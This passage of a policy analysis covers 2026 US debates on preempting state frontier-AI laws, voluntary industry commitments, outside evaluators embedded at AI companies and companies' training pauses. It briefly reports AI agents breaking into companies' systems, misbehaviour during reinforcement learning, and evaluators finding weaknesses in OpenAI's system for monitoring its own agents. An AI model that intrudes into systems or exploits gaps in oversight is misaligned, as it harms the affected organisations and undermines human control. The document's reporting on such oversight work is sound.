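He may be right about the law, but pressure can work without a court ruling. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI used in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any judgment, the state replaced the law with a narrower one based largely on giving notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because Colorado politicians and businesses had wanted changes for some time.

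In February the White House told the leader of Utah's state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back.

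Meanwhile, Congress moved towards combining federal duties with limits on the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft in June, and that one safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze, warning that companies would use the freeze in court to get state measures struck down.

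In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Most of what California, New York and Illinois had required falls into these areas. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchasing. The bill came close to the ceiling Brennan and colleagues had feared a year earlier.

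The bill changed direction after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, which no state law in the table requires.

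Industry's main objection to a floor is that companies would still face different rules in different states. In a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, called for "a harmonized national approach" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). CCIA claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), most of that is extra tax revenue, and the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Conflicting rules are a nuisance, but the main frontier laws resemble one another and cover only a handful of very rich companies.

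Butler answered in the same debate that Congress should adopt the strongest protections the states have found. That would give companies one standard and use the states' experience to raise it. Fiefia would let Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes a long freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

A federal floor is still far from becoming law. With 56 seats, Democrats don't have the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Democrats will probably need Republican support, and they may have to give up the provision that lets stricter state laws remain in force to get it.

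### Did the first laws cause the later ones?

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so California's law can't have inspired the New York bill, although it did shape the final text. Illinois acted after both, and its audits are the best example so far of a state building on earlier laws. But California's legislature had already approved audits in 2024, so the idea didn't depend on the success of a disclosure law.

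Growing public concern could also have produced all of these laws, with no law causing the next. AI became more capable, and agents broke into real companies' systems. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Trahan rewrote her bill within weeks of the election. She had state laws to protect, but the new majority seems a more likely reason for the timing.

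Demand for regulation was still strong at the time of the election, even though three states had already passed frontier AI laws, and this counts against the complacency argument. Demand might have been stronger without those laws, but based on the experiments, we would expect more people to have felt that legislators had done enough. However, most voters may not have heard of SB 53, in which case it couldn't have reassured them.

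The mechanisms that strengthened the Montreal Protocol have barely had time to do the same for AI rules. California's first public summary of incidents is due in 2027, New York's law takes effect the same year, and Illinois's audits start in 2028. The public learned of the most important accidents of 2026 from the companies involved. If Amodei is right that a much more dangerous group of agents could appear within six to twelve months of his September essay, it could arrive before the first Illinois audit.

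## What partial arrangements among AI developers have changed since 2023

Voluntary arrangements among AI developers predate the state laws. The first two date from July 2023, and four more had followed by December 2026. None of the six includes a penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

| Arrangement | Who joined | Notable absentees | What members promised | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
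| White House commitments, July 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia | xAI, Mistral, all Chinese developers | Eight promises on testing, security and public reporting | Public evidence that the average company did about half of what it promised |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, then Amazon and Meta in May 2024 | xAI, Nvidia, all Chinese developers | To exchange safety information | Technical reports, and some sharing of information about risks |
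| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, including xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) | DeepSeek, Alibaba | To publish a safety framework by February 2025 | About 12 frameworks, most of them thin |
| White House accord, September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon, all Chinese and European developers | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Deadlines for all four, and the first outside assessments |
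| Paris call, 9 November 2026 | Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, with six governments | Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Amazon, all Chinese developers | Outside evaluation, incident reports, a way to shut models down | Too early to tell |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Meta and xAI are not among the companies named in the press | Ten general principles | Too early to tell |

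OpenAI and Anthropic joined all six arrangements. xAI seems to have joined only two, and DeepSeek none. In the chemical industry, Responsible Care attracted heavy polluters, but the AI arrangements seem to attract the companies that already take the most precautions, or at least publish the most about them. Comparing members with outsiders is therefore weak evidence of what membership changed.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

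In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration. They said they would test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

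In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and test. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

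On average, the companies passed 53 per cent of the tests. OpenAI did best with 25 out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23, while Apple passed four. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

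Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 had published nothing that earned credit, and none passed all three tests. The paper gives the average score for this promise as both 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure is compatible with its scores for individual companies. Some of the low scores matter less because a thief has little reason to steal from a company that doesn't train powerful models, and secrecy about security can be a sensible precaution.

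The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring, so the two-month head start probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing practices better.

The data on individual companies support this. Six of the first seven signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and these six had the highest scores, with an average of 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the forum and scored 37 per cent, less than the average for the later group. Inflection is only one case, but signing early doesn't seem to have made it more careful. The difference is more likely to come from the size and resources of the six forum members, or from the forum itself.

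The study has other limits:

- A company that kept a promise in private scored zero, although most of the promises didn't require it to publish anything.
- Some companies passed tests that hardly applied to them. The average score for labelling AI-generated content was 92 per cent, partly because half of the companies made no audio or visual models and so had nothing to label.
- Several promises were so vague that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta passed the test on protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms hinders the detection of abuse.

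Wang and colleagues' figures show that many signatories gave the public little reason to believe they had kept their word. The figures don't show how much good the commitments did, because the study did not score the same companies before July 2023 or compare them with companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they have done, including what they changed because of the agreement. Such reports would have made their own study much more informative.

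### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set out what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

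By around the deadline, about 12 of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework, though xAI's was only a draft. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among those that had not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks before the summit, so the commitments can account for at most nine. That is still a good result for an unenforced promise, especially since the nine included Meta, Amazon and xAI. The deadline probably helped, because anyone could check on the day whether a company had published its framework.

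The frameworks themselves were much less impressive. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Most companies set no numerical limit on the risk they would accept and did not specify which capabilities would make them stop development. SaferAI calculated that a company that copied the best practice from every framework would score only 52 per cent, which is roughly the most the race to the top could have achieved at that point. SaferAI campaigns for stricter standards, so its criteria are probably demanding.

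Nobody could do much when a company seemed to break its promise. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause also seems to conflict with its Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't control. But the Seoul commitments let each company define intolerable risk for itself, so a breach would be hard to prove.

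A company that had already written a safety framework to meet the Seoul summit commitments had less reason to fight later laws in California and the EU that required one.

### From a one-page accord to deadlines

The White House accord came largely from the industry. Stan reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He circulated a draft before the lunch on 29 September, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. A company that writes its own rules can make them easy to comply with. But Zuckerberg's involvement may have brought in Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code of practice a year earlier.

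Under the accord, each company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. Both report to an independent committee of the board. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the companies agreed on neither a common auditor nor a common method of testing. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage in which they accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

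The accord had no timetable at first. That changed on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six signatories. According to CNA (2026), they agreed on two dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

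The wording on the board committee is weaker than the wording on the auditor, and the deadlines carry no penalties. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

Still, the accord became more specific within about two months, without a new law or new signatories. If the Seoul deadline is any guide, most of the six will probably hire an auditor by the end of the year. It is much less certain that the auditor will be able to look where the problems are. The chemical industry's experience with certification suggests that this access matters more than whether there is an auditor.

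The deadlines change nothing for Microsoft and Amazon. However, both companies signed the voluntary 2023 and Seoul commitments, and Microsoft later signed the texts agreed in Paris and London.

### Paris and Dumfries House

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together government leaders and AI executives, some by video. The resulting Paris call sets more concrete duties than the accord in some respects. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models and build in ways to shut them down. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays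 for large-scale damage.

NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) gives the list of signatories provided by the Canadian prime minister's office. The governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The American treasury secretary and the British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, but their countries are not on the list. Others can still sign the text. Libnanews (2026) notes that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions.

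The Dumfries House Principles began with a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises conferences on transatlantic relations, drafted the text and published it on 4 December. One principle is that developers should rigorously test capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Another is that people must remain responsible for decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone medical care. According to ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026), the drafters did not intend to prescribe a system of regulation.

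The public could check whether the repository promised in Paris exists and which companies contribute to it, but almost any developer could claim to follow the principle that prudence at the frontier is common sense. The principles may still help prepare for something stronger. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The chairman of China's expert committee on AI governance attended the September meeting, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*, though the press has not named any Chinese company among the signatories.

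The same article describes how easily voluntary cooperation with governments can lapse. Britain's AI Security Institute told members of parliament in September that Anthropic had not given it the Mythos 5.1 model to test before release. No other government institute outside the United States got early access either. Anthropic has joined every arrangement in the table and was one of only two companies that in 2024 could show they shared private information with the US government. If even Anthropic sometimes leaves a government out, other governments can't rely on voluntary access to learn about new capabilities first.

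### What became of the embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators had already criticised AI companies in public before Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that was too small and imprecise to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning for a joint report on the danger of agents causing harm inside the companies. Each company could decide which of its confidential evidence METR disclosed, but none could edit the report.

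OpenAI tried a closer arrangement from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators were not free to reveal what it had removed.

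The exercise is good evidence that evaluators can make one company safer whatever its competitors do. But people outside OpenAI learned fairly little from it, so it did much less to inform governments or reassure rivals.

In September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators more freedom. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic said that this account did not describe all of its discussions accurately, and OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information.

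The companies have some reason to worry, since knowing how a model works often helps in judging its dangers. But evaluators who depend on a company for access may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood said that when they wrote their report on the Hugging Face attack, they weighed the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because they found gaps in the data and received more complete records only on their last visit.

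The two companies ended up with quite different arrangements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR researchers at the highest level of access, and other organisations with less | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, under agreements signed on 16 November |
| What they examine | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | One agreed subject each, such as misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning |
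| Access | Company laptops, offices and roughly the tools of an internal risk team | Selected models, records and staff for the agreed subject |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block METR's reports but can ask it to remove narrow categories of information | Varies; Apollo will publish two reports, but Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish. So Anthropic largely kept its promise with METR, but not with every evaluator.

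Anthropic's first choice, Accenture's AI business Faculty, was less convincing. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. An open letter by evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

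OpenAI fell well short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of the four evaluators but says their access is nothing like an employee's. They can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Apollo's team will stay for four months and Transluce's for six weeks. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour but got a narrower assignment. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, the first task in Amodei's plan.

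OpenAI also made its staff more nervous about talking to outsiders. In October it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, evaluators learn less if employees think a candid conversation could end their careers.

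Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI never made the same promise. They agreed only to hire an external auditor or evaluator under the accord.

These events are the clearest test so far of the race to the top. OpenAI copied Anthropic's commitment in a weaker form, and four more companies adopted a much weaker version through the accord. It is uncertain how much Anthropic's example contributed, because all six companies were under pressure after the attack on Hugging Face and an outside audit was an obvious response.

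### The pauses of 2026 and what rivals did

OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some of their own work in 2026. The writer M.G. Siegler thought in August that the frontier seemed almost paused, though he noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. He traced the change to Anthropic's Mythos models, whose hacking abilities made the company cautious about releasing them.

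| When | What a company held back | What others released around that time |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI announced on the 18th that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. | xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August), a DeepSeek test model (21 August), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) |
| August | Anthropic announced on the 31st that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (from 3 September) |
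| Late September | OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as The Wall Street Journal reported on the 28th. | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (announced 30 September, with restricted access at first) |

In November Anthropic added its delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of its next model.

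Competitors kept releasing models while one company held back, and a pause needn't stop a company's own releases. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 the day after it disclosed its pause, and OpenAI began to roll out Astra less than a week after it restarted its largest run. Both companies were making particular kinds of work safer, a more modest aim than slowing the whole field.

Meta and Google may have followed their example. In mid-September Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, though he also suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together. Google initially restricted Gemini 4 Argon. But neither company is known to have said that it was responding to a rival's pause. Anthropic's delay in November came after two pauses at OpenAI, but Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September.

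Releases are also a poor guide to how fast companies are developing new models. A company usually finishes most of a model's training well before launch, so a rival that released a model in September could have slowed or sped up its training in August without outsiders noticing. To tell whether rivals responded, outsiders would need to know how much computing power each company used for training each week, which companies don't publish.

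Even a simultaneous slowdown would not prove that one company had influenced another, because all the leading American developers had the same reasons for caution that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had both discovered accidents in their own tests, and more than a thousand employees of frontier developers had asked for ways to slow down. Any company that expected the government to inspect its next model also had a good reason to fix it first. In June Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August, two weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause, to discuss rules for such models.

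Siegler mentions less flattering explanations. The companies may have wanted to control spending before going public, or may have run short of computing power. A pause for these reasons is just as useful while it lasts, but it is a poor basis for predicting the next one.

Not all developers outside the accord tried to take advantage. Siegler reports that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon both said they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit whichever of the two is ahead. When Huang met the king in September, he rejected calls for a general slowdown but said a company should hold back a product that isn't safe enough "and keep engineering" (The Korea Times, *The king and AI*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic largely did this in 2026. This approach requires no agreement with anybody, but it leaves each company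 to decide what is safe enough.

The pauses were also too short to test the main argument against unilateral restraint, which is that competitors will overtake a developer that pauses. Two weeks is less than a tenth of the American developers' estimated six-month lead over China, so a company could pause for that long several times without losing its place to a Chinese rival. No developer has yet tried a pause long enough for competitors to overtake it.

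Someone would need to confirm that a longer pause was real. METR's researchers at Anthropic have enough access to find out whether the company delayed its pretraining run, and they can publish what they find. No evaluator has been asked to check at OpenAI.
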